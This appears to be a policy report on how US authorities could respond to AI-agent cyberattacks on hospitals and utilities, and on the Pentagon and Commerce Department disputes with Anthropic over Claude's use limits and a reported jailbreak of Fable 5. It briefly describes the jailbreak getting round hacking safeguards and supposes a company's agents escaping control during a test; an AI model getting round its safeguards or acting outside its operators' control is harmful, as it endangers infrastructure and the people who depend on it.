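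Victims of an attack do not yet have to report it to CISA. Congress created a reporting requirement in 2022, but it takes effect only once CISA issues a final rule. CISA sent the rule to the White House budget office on 1 October 2026, after missing its September target, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The rule would give about 316,000 organisations 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* predicts that it will take effect in early 2027. The 2024 draft exempts most water systems, because they serve 3,300 people or fewer.

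Until then, the duties depend on the sector. Hospitals must tell the federal health department if an intruder got into patients' data, but they have up to 60 days. Water utilities have no comparable federal duty, although some states have their own rules. On the Monday of the attack, the federal government would therefore depend mostly on victims choosing to call, which many would do because they want help.

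Seventy-two hours is also a long time in this kind of attack. Some ARTEX attackers took less than three hours per break-in. At three hours each, a single agent could break into 24 organisations, one after another, before the first report was due. Australia gives operators 12 hours to report an attack that has a significant impact on an essential service, and EU rules require an early warning within 24 hours. Even reports made this quickly are more useful for working out what happened than for stopping an attack under way.

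A hospital that does call can pass on technical details, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, so that other hospitals can block them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes this legally safer. Its protections include an exemption from antitrust law and confidential treatment of business information (Brown, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*).

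These protections are in force only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. They lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. The House has voted to extend them to 2035 in its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version had stalled, and Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants changes to protect free speech. Another short extension is possible, because the previous funding bill carried the current one and The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports talks on a new funding bill to last until late March. Congress made February's renewal retroactive, which covered the earlier gap, but a hospital's lawyer asked for advice during another lapse could not know whether Congress would do that again.

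### Who may enter a private network?

CISA can normally send specialists to a victim only if the victim agrees. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission, but exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies. FBI agents still normally ask a judge for a warrant before entering a computer without the owner's consent. Since 2016, a single judge has been able to approve remote searches of hacked computers across the country.

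In 2021 the FBI used such a warrant to delete back doors from hundreds of servers running Microsoft's Exchange email software, without telling the owners first. It did not patch the flaw or look for other malicious programs. The method worked because the FBI could send much the same command to every server. AI agents may get into each hospital in a different way, so the FBI might need a different method for each one. A mistake could stop equipment that patients depend on.

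US emergency powers vary by sector. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order power companies to take protective steps. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue orders to a water system when an attack threatens people's health and local authorities have not acted. No comparable federal power covers hospitals' computers.

Australia goes further, with a 2021 law under which the government can order its signals intelligence agency to intervene in the computer systems of a critical infrastructure company that is unwilling or unable to deal with a serious attack. This is a last resort, and the prime minister and defence minister must both agree to it. In their May letter, the House members raised a similar possibility for the United States.

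Such a power would be most useful when one victim endangers others, for example if a utility ignores calls while AI agents use its computers to attack its neighbours. But outsiders don't know how the plant works, and could do more damage than the attackers. A power to disconnect a hacked computer from the internet would be less risky than a power to change what is on it, though some utilities can't run without remote connections.

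### Who is in charge?

By Monday evening, the four states have probably shared what they know about the attack. A governor can declare an emergency and call in the National Guard's cyber specialists, as Minnesota's did in July 2025 after an attack on the city of Saint Paul. But each governor commands only their own state's Guard.

A 2016 directive from President Barack Obama divides the work among federal agencies. The FBI leads in pursuing the attackers, CISA leads in helping victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gathers what the spy agencies know. In a serious case, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to share information and agree on who does what. They did so in December 2020, after Russian spies used software from the company SolarWinds to break into federal departments.

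The group has no powers beyond those its members already have. CSIS describes it as an informal forum, and CISA cannot direct the other agencies. Suppose the FBI wants to leave one of the attackers' servers running for a day to try to identify them. CISA wants internet providers to block the server immediately because AI agents on it are still changing settings at a water plant. The agencies have to agree or take the dispute to the White House, and the AI agents keep changing the plant's settings in the meantime.

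CSIS proposes a physical operations centre for the group and a lead agency with more authority, possibly CISA. It also wants the government to expand CISA's partnership with industry and to rehearse the most dangerous attacks with infrastructure owners.

A shared room would help if phones and email failed or if the attackers were reading them. This is a real possibility, since Bracken reports recent breaches at both the FBI and the CIA. But CSIS's list of participants leaves out the health department and the EPA, which deal with hospitals and water, though it includes the Department of Energy. The officials who disagree about the server could also still disagree after meeting in person.

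A stronger lead agency would settle that dispute, but CISA is an awkward choice. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security, and a cabinet secretary or a general is unlikely to take orders from CISA's director. It also knows less than the FBI about the investigation, so it might destroy a lead that would have ended the attack sooner. A narrower rule may be enough. For example, when an attack endangers lives, CISA's request to block a server could take effect after two hours unless the White House decides otherwise. The president could probably order this without a new law, and agencies could use exercises to test whether two hours is the right limit.

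The administration is instead moving authority towards the White House. On 25 November it announced that its cyber policy and operations teams would come under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. This could close part of the gap, because council officials can quickly take a dispute to the president.

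However, several of the people in charge are temporary. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who holds two other posts, is filling in as national cyber director after Sean Cairncross was removed in November. Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, but the Senate has not yet confirmed her. CISA has only an acting director.

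### How many people could CISA send?

If each of the 55 victims needed a team of five, CISA would have to find 275 people at once. Roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, left the agency in the first months of Trump's second term, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. That would have left a little over 2,000, many of whom work on physical security or emergency communications. About 40% of posts in key areas were vacant, according to an internal memo from November 2025. The White House's fiscal 2026 budget proposal would have cut CISA from 3,732 posts to 2,649.

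CISA is hiring again. In June it planned to fill 329 "mission-critical" posts and expected to make about 180 offers that month, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). In September about 250 recruits were still waiting for security clearance. On 25 November the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected over 400 more in the coming months and had waived its hiring limits.

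At a congressional hearing six days earlier, lawmakers heard that CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer people than in January 2025. If that figure already counts the 200 new staff, hiring the next 400 would close about two-fifths of the gap.

The administration denies that the cuts weakened the country's defences. A senior official told reporters in 2025 that CISA had grown too ambitious and drifted from its mission, and that some of the White House's progress had to stay secret. CISA kept issuing warnings during that autumn's federal shutdown. The government has also hired nearly 500 engineers from the private sector through a separate programme, the US Tech Force.

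Don Bacon, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on military cyber policy, said that the administration had weakened CISA and that the agency should be growing, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. A committee aide told a panel covered by MeriTalk that House Democrats, who take control in January, may try to reverse the cuts.

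CISA's warnings are weak evidence that it could cope with the Monday attack, because a few good specialists can write a warning for the whole country, while helping 55 victims at once takes many people. Private firms would do most of the repair work, as they usually do after ransomware attacks. They too could run short of staff, and hospitals that already had contracts with them would probably get help first.

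### What can officials tell the public?

By Tuesday, people want to know who did it. Under the 2016 directive, federal agencies generally leave it to victims to inform the public, and coordinate with them before making their own statements. In an attack this large, though, senior officials would probably have to speak publicly within hours, when they may still know very little, as the outages of November 2026 show.

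On Friday 13 November, radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-flying aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide for more than four hours. Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* reported speculation about the FAA's new AI tools, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin did not rule out a cyberattack. The following Tuesday, Mullin said the recent outages came from ageing computers, not attacks. The same day, Clayton made his remark about patching trouble at banks, technology companies and airlines. No official appears to have blamed AI for the ground stop itself.

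The technical explanations took longer. FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House committee on 1 December that a technician had failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. The technician returned on 13 November and "forced it through", unaware that the fibre-optic line had a fault, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The router then flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

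Transport Secretary Sean Duffy gave senators a third version on 2 December. According to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*, he said that the equipment worked but the configuration was wrong, and that L3Harris had still not handed over its logs. The three accounts differ on who was at fault, but all describe an upgrade that went wrong. None involves AI, a security patch or an intruder. If Clayton's remark about airlines referred to the ground stop, it was mistaken.

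This was an easy case to investigate. Investigators soon knew which router had failed, no intruder was erasing evidence, and the network isn't connected to the internet, according to Jalopnik. The FAA still needed nearly three weeks to reach a preliminary finding. Less seems to be public about the Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase outages of the same period. Press reports attribute JPMorgan's to a software problem, which could mean an ordinary bug or a bad patch.

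Long before officials knew the cause of the Monday attack, they could say which hospitals were turning ambulances away and whether the water was safe. They would also face pressure to name a culprit, and an early guess would be hard to take back. Afterwards, an independent inquiry could sort out conflicting accounts. The ROOT CAUSE Act, one of four Republican bills described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents without punishing anyone. The administration dismissed the members of a similar board in January 2025.

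### Who may strike back?

A hospital cannot legally hack its attackers, even to get its own data back. The 2015 information-sharing law lets companies defend their networks, but does not cover measures that damage someone else's computers. The FBI can seize servers in the United States with a court's approval, and it can ask other countries to seize servers within their borders.

Only the president, or someone he authorises, can order the military to respond. A 2018 law supports Cyber Command action against continuing cyberattack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The defense secretary must tell Congress about sensitive operations within 48 hours. Under international law, a state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments accept that a cyberattack can qualify if its effects are similar. Deaths in several hospitals might meet that test, but a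 locked billing system would not.

All of this requires knowing who attacked. The FBI blamed North Korea for the destructive 2014 hack of Sony Pictures 25 days after the company discovered it. The United States took about seven months to publicly blame North Korea for the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Identifying the AI model used would not help much, because spies and criminals can download the same one.

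A quick counterattack could also hit the wrong people. The agents may be running on a server that the attackers rented or stole from a company in an allied country, and other organisations may depend on it. Blocking the server's traffic at the American end would protect the hospitals while investigators found out who was behind the attack.

### Can governments deter or disrupt the attackers?

Deterrence can work by threatening punishment or by making an attack less likely to benefit the attacker. Punishment works best against states, because they have territory, trade and armed forces to lose. Criminals have less to fear if they stay anonymous or live in a country that will not extradite them. Governments therefore also try to disrupt their work by arresting them and seizing their money and equipment.

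The Justice Department has done this on a large scale against fraud. In November it announced charges against more than 800 people, and the FBI said it had seized nearly $17 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *US DOJ touts "largest-ever" crackdown on scammers across the globe*. The FBI and its foreign partners had dismantled 29 compounds where scammers worked, many of them victims of human trafficking. But a compound is easier to find than a few people with AI agents, like the South Korean gang that used ARTEX.

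Technology companies can help when criminals depend on their services. Earlier in 2026, Google sued to take over the domains of a China-based group that used AI to write scam messages and copy companies' websites, while the FBI pursued the people behind it, according to HotHardware's *FBI And Google Crush AI Scam Ring Behind 1.59 Million Phishing URLs*. Losing domains hurts a group like this because its victims have to visit its websites.

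Governments have less to seize when attackers use an open-weight model. Attackers who run the model on their own computers have no developer account for investigators to search, and if police seize those computers, they can run a copy elsewhere. Police can still try to seize rented computers, recover ransom payments and arrest the attackers. In 2021, for example, the US Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million of the $4.4 million ransom that Colonial Pipeline had paid.

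The FBI's Countershift, a 90-day guidance campaign that began on 30 November, aims to make attacks less successful. The FBI is running it through all 55 of its field offices. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* lists the campaign's advice, which includes deciding beforehand who can act in an emergency and planning how to keep essential services running. A hospital that had already decided who may disconnect its network would lose less time on the Monday morning. The campaign does nothing to catch the attackers, and it is too early to tell how many organisations will follow the advice.

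CISA's more active October strategy calls for finding intruders in critical infrastructure and removing them before they do damage, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. This could work against spies who wait in a network for years, but it would do less against AI agents that break in and attack on the same day. It still depends on owners giving CISA access to their networks.

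### Could Washington ask Beijing?

Suppose that on Wednesday investigators trace some of the agents to servers in China. The government may have ordered the attack, criminals may have rented the servers, or a Chinese company may have lost control of its agents during a test. A direct line to Beijing would let US officials ask what happened before they retaliated.

On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents count or what information each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). On 12 November,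 EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working or that the dialogue had met.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest how the channel might work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without domestic reporting, Beijing might truthfully say it knew nothing about a Chinese company's runaway agents.

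A channel also works only if the other government answers. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The United States has had more success with a line to Russia, which the two governments set up for cyber incidents in 2013. The Obama administration used it in 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the presidential election, although the message did not settle the dispute.

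Either side could lie, and a detailed question would reveal some of what American investigators can see. The first message could avoid much of this problem by giving only the servers' addresses and the time of the attack, and asking China to shut the servers down. China could do that without admitting anything. If the servers kept attacking hospitals after a clear request, the president would have a stronger case for acting against them, but still no proof of who had sent the agents.

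## Can a government stop or compel a private developer?

Most of the arrangements described so far depend on developers' consent. In 2026 the US government twice tried to overrule a developer, Anthropic in both cases. The Pentagon wanted the company to supply its Claude models on the government's terms, and punished it for keeping two limits on their military use. The Commerce Department later made it stop giving foreigners access to its newest models.

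### The Pentagon asks for "all lawful uses"

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

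In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI can learn about people when they wrote surveillance law.

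The Pentagon held that commanders answer to the president and the law, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. In a war, that could lead to deaths. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

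On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplying the military. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March.

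### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that define a supply chain risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
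| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| State in early December | Struck down | In force, with a request for rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic might sabotage Claude. Once the company hands over a model, it cannot change the model, switch it off or see how the military uses it. A four-page memo by Michael had suggested otherwise, but in court the government gave up that claim and argued instead that it could not trust the company. The memo also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism,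 and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors from all dealings with the company, but she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The Washington court had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during the war with Iran.

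In September two of the three judges upheld the designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that they read "manipulate" to include training a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the supplier's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority also accepted Hegseth's view that a clean break was better than reviewing each use of Claude, and found that the failed contract talks, not Anthropic's public statements, had led to the ban. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it do.

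The different wording of the laws explains much of the split, but not the disagreement about free speech. The contract dispute is a good explanation for why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but a poor one for Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, which only Lin had to judge. Michael's memo listed the company's dealings with the press among the reasons the risk it posed had grown, so it is hard to say that speech played no part.

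The majority's reading could apply far beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether it would cover a cloud provider that shuts off service over unpaid bills. The law still requires a finding that milder measures would not be enough, but the court deferred to Hegseth on that finding, so the requirement may not restrain a future secretary much.

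The government's better argument was that nobody can fully predict how a model will behave. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true, but the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, and it kept buying those models.

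### Former officials and the state of the case

Many former officials sided with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists March briefs from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and from former senior national security officials. In October, Leon Panetta and others urged the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that supporters argued Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

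Former service secretaries know how much the military depends on willing suppliers, so their views deserve more weight on whether the ban was wise than on what "manipulate" means in a statute. The government also has support from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that Lin had underrated the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

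Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed it on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. For now, the Pentagon can bar its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Civilian agencies may use Claude. The NSA, though part of the Defense Department, kept working with Anthropic after the March designation.

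On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a weak source that reposts other outlets' reports. He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. In the San Francisco record, Anthropic insists only on the two narrower limits.

The ban has not made Anthropic give way. The company estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. But the day before Michael's interview, its shares began trading at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Anthropic has enough other customers to keep refusing, whereas a procurement ban can ruin a firm that depends on military contracts.

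### The order of 12 June

In June the government complained that Anthropic's limits were too weak. That week the company had released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

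Such an order was possible because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it took both models offline for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that someone had told the government about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, a user asked Fable to read some code and fix any flaws, and the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. This account comes from Anthropic, which is subject to the order, and the government has not published its own.

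The government had reasonable grounds for concern. Anthropic itself had said in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. A jailbreak that worked on every kind of request would have given anyone with a Fable account similar hacking skills. An official who received a credible report of one might want to suspend access before investigating, because an exploit cannot be withdrawn once someone has it.

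But an order based on nationality was poorly suited to that danger because, as written, it would have left American criminals with access and cut off defenders in allied countries. The order makes more sense if the government mainly feared foreign spies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's later letter refers to "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means technology reaching someone who should not have it.

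Ten days earlier, Trump had signed the order on voluntary testing. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that the order ruled out requiring a licence for new models, but Commerce then in effect required one for two of them. Anthropic says the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but this did not prevent the clash.

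### The protest and the return of access

On 14 June more than 50 security leaders from large American companies asked the administration to lift the restrictions. According to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026), they argued that the order would slow software repairs while attackers had other tools. They also said that rival models, including China's Kimi 2.7, could find flaws and write exploits about as well, and that Chinese open models were only months behind the best American ones.

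These arguments weaken each other. If other models were nearly as good, defenders could have used them, and losing Fable and Mythos 5 for a few weeks would have done them little harm. Anthropic's announcement also suggests that defenders who already had the older Mythos Preview kept it. The comparison with Kimi probably overstated Kimi's ability, given how badly the newer Kimi K3 did in NIST's exploit tests.

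The signatories had a stronger case on procedure. Alex Stamos, who signed the letter, told Reuters that rules should be based on evidence, define what they forbid and apply to everyone, and that "none of those standards was followed here". He also understood from conversations with people involved that Anthropic and the outside party that reported the jailbreak disagreed about how serious it was. The government could have asked a neutral expert to settle that within days.

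On 26 June Commerce let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable returned to the public the next day. In a letter reported by the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks on its own initiative and to cooperate with the government. He also said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

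None of this explains what changed. "Alignment" could mean that Anthropic had closed one gap in the safeguards or that officials had asked for changes to the model's behaviour. The government gained little from 18 days of disruption if Anthropic only promised to do what it says it was already doing. If Anthropic changed the model at officials' request, its customers have reason to want to know how.

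No court ruled on the Commerce Department's order. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the 2018 export control law exempts such decisions from most ordinary judicial review, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. The Pentagon had to hand over its memos and defend them in court, but Commerce never had to explain its order publicly, even though that order affected far more people.

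### What American law allows

| Tool | What it permits | Use on an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Requiring a licence before foreigners get a technology, even inside the United States | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| Procurement bans | Keeping a supplier out of government systems and contractors' work on them | Claude since March 2026 |
| Defense Production Act | Putting defence orders first and demanding information from industry | Reporting duties from 2023 to 2025, and a threat against Anthropic in 2026 |
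| Emergency powers | Blocking dealings with foreigners, or taking control of communications networks in wartime | None known |
| Licensing by statute | Forbidding release without approval | No federal law |

Export controls come closest to a power to stop a model, but only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. A developer that had checked its users' nationalities could have kept serving Americans. The Biden administration had planned to require licences for exporting the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

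The Defense Production Act is the main tool for compelling a company to supply something. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on their largest models and safety tests, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hegseth's threat to Anthropic went much further than requiring reports. The act lets the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders, but Commerce Department rules normally allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms, and the government could have replied that no company may set conditions on national defence. No court has decided the question.

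Emergency powers are narrower than they sound. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and it is aimed at dealings in which foreigners have an interest. A 1934 law lets the president take over or close communications networks in a war. That power might cover a data centre's connections, but using it would also cut off the centre's other customers. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. A president who seized a developer's computers today would face the same objection.

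Officials can also influence developers without using legal power. On 26 June, the day some partners regained Mythos 5, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. OpenAI may have agreed with officials about the risk, but it had also just seen a competitor lose its two best models for two weeks.

### What Brussels can do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

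Under the act, the Commission can evaluate a model only if it has asked for information and received too little, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A company can respond before the Commission fines it and can appeal to the EU's courts. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding.

The Commission would have had to name its legal ground for responding to the June jailbreak, and it could have applied a restriction to all users in Europe, regardless of nationality. The Commission would probably have taken longer than an afternoon to act, which is a drawback if the jailbreak was dangerous. It could not have helped Hegseth's European counterparts, because the act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

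The Commission also has less leverage over the companies because most are American and could leave the European market if they disliked an order. Recalling a model in Europe would not stop attackers elsewhere from using it. No restriction under the new powers appears to have become public by early December, so the speed and strength of those powers are still untested.

### The case for the state

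Supporters of state authority point out that the public bears the harm. If someone uses a model to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer, though they had no say in its release. This supports giving the public some say over releases, but it doesn't show that the state will protect the public in every dispute. The June order also burdened people who had no part in the decision, since Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. In the Pentagon case, the risk to the public would have been mass surveillance by the state itself.

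They also point out that developers have commercial reasons to release models. Anthropic released Fable to the public two months after warning how dangerous Mythos was, while acknowledging that someone would probably find a general jailbreak eventually. But it had kept Mythos Preview from most paying customers and risked billions of dollars in business by refusing the Pentagon. On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*.

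So profit is not the only motive, although caution can also be good for business because a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff. Anthropic has had public shareholders only since November, and they may be less patient with delays. A rule offers weak protection if it works only while a company's founders choose restraint.

The state knows things about foreign hackers that no company can know, which gives some support to the claim that only the state has the intelligence and the mandate to decide. But in neither case did it show that it had used such knowledge. As far as outsiders can tell, the June order rested on a third party's technical report, which Anthropic could examine as well as officials could. The Pentagon's file contained no technical explanation of how Anthropic might tamper with Claude. The government may have secret evidence in the June case, but it could have shown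 it to a judge in private.

The government's strongest argument is its electoral mandate. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and Amodei accepted that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions. But the mandate only lets officials use the powers that Congress gave them. Lin found that Hegseth's actions against Anthropic exceeded his powers under one law, while the Washington court found that he had stayed within his powers under another.

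Finally, the state must be able to act without making defence worse. The June order took a strong model away from defenders for at least two weeks, although many had alternatives. The Pentagon's ban deprived the military of a tool that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities", though according to Freedom Bunker, the military still relied on Claude in the Iran war after the talks had failed. Neither action is known to have caused or prevented a successful attack. Narrower measures would have done less damage. Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to block the reported technique, and the Pentagon could have let the contract end.

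### The case for the developer

The usual argument for leaving control with developers is that they know their models best. In June, Anthropic could reproduce the reported jailbreak and compare the result with what other models do, which the government apparently had not done. Anthropic had also tested Claude for use in autonomous weapons and thought it unreliable. But the company was judging its own product both times, and an outsider found the weakness in Fable's safeguards despite what Anthropic describes as thousands of hours of testing.

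Developers can also act more precisely than the state. They can close one account, block one kind of request or withdraw one model, whereas the state based its June restriction on nationality because that is what export law deals with. This is a good reason to let developers carry out restrictions, but a weaker reason to let them decide when one is needed, because a company that can act within minutes may still prefer not to.

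A more serious argument is that private companies can check abuse by the state. If a government wanted to use AI to watch its own citizens, a supplier's refusal would slow it down and alert the public. The Pentagon dispute is the clearest example so far, but it also shows the weakness of relying on companies. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic raised. A refusal protects people only while every capable supplier also refuses, and a government can always use an open-weight model instead.

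Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles OpenAI published in July, which say its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. As written, these are much the same limits for which the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. Either OpenAI's limits are weaker than they look, as he claimed, or the Pentagon could have accepted Anthropic's without endangering anyone.

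Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its objection was to how Commerce had acted. OpenAI describes its role as helping to inform decisions about national security, not making them alone.

The two cases suggest that the state has a good claim to the power to stop a release, but a much weaker claim to the power to make a company drop its own limits. A dangerous model can hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and no other buyer or seller can prevent that. But a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, as Hegseth said he could, or build what it needs. Compulsion would be easier to defend if one company had the only model that could stop an attack already under way, though even then an order to lend the model for a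 few weeks would be enough.

### Between public and private control

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the five Democratic senators who called for public rules on 3 August also asked the administration nine questions about how officials restrict access to models. They asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, whether export law applies to foreigners inside the United States, and how a company can present evidence and appeal. They also asked under what authority officials request changes to a model while threatening a penalty. They gave the administration 30 days to reply.

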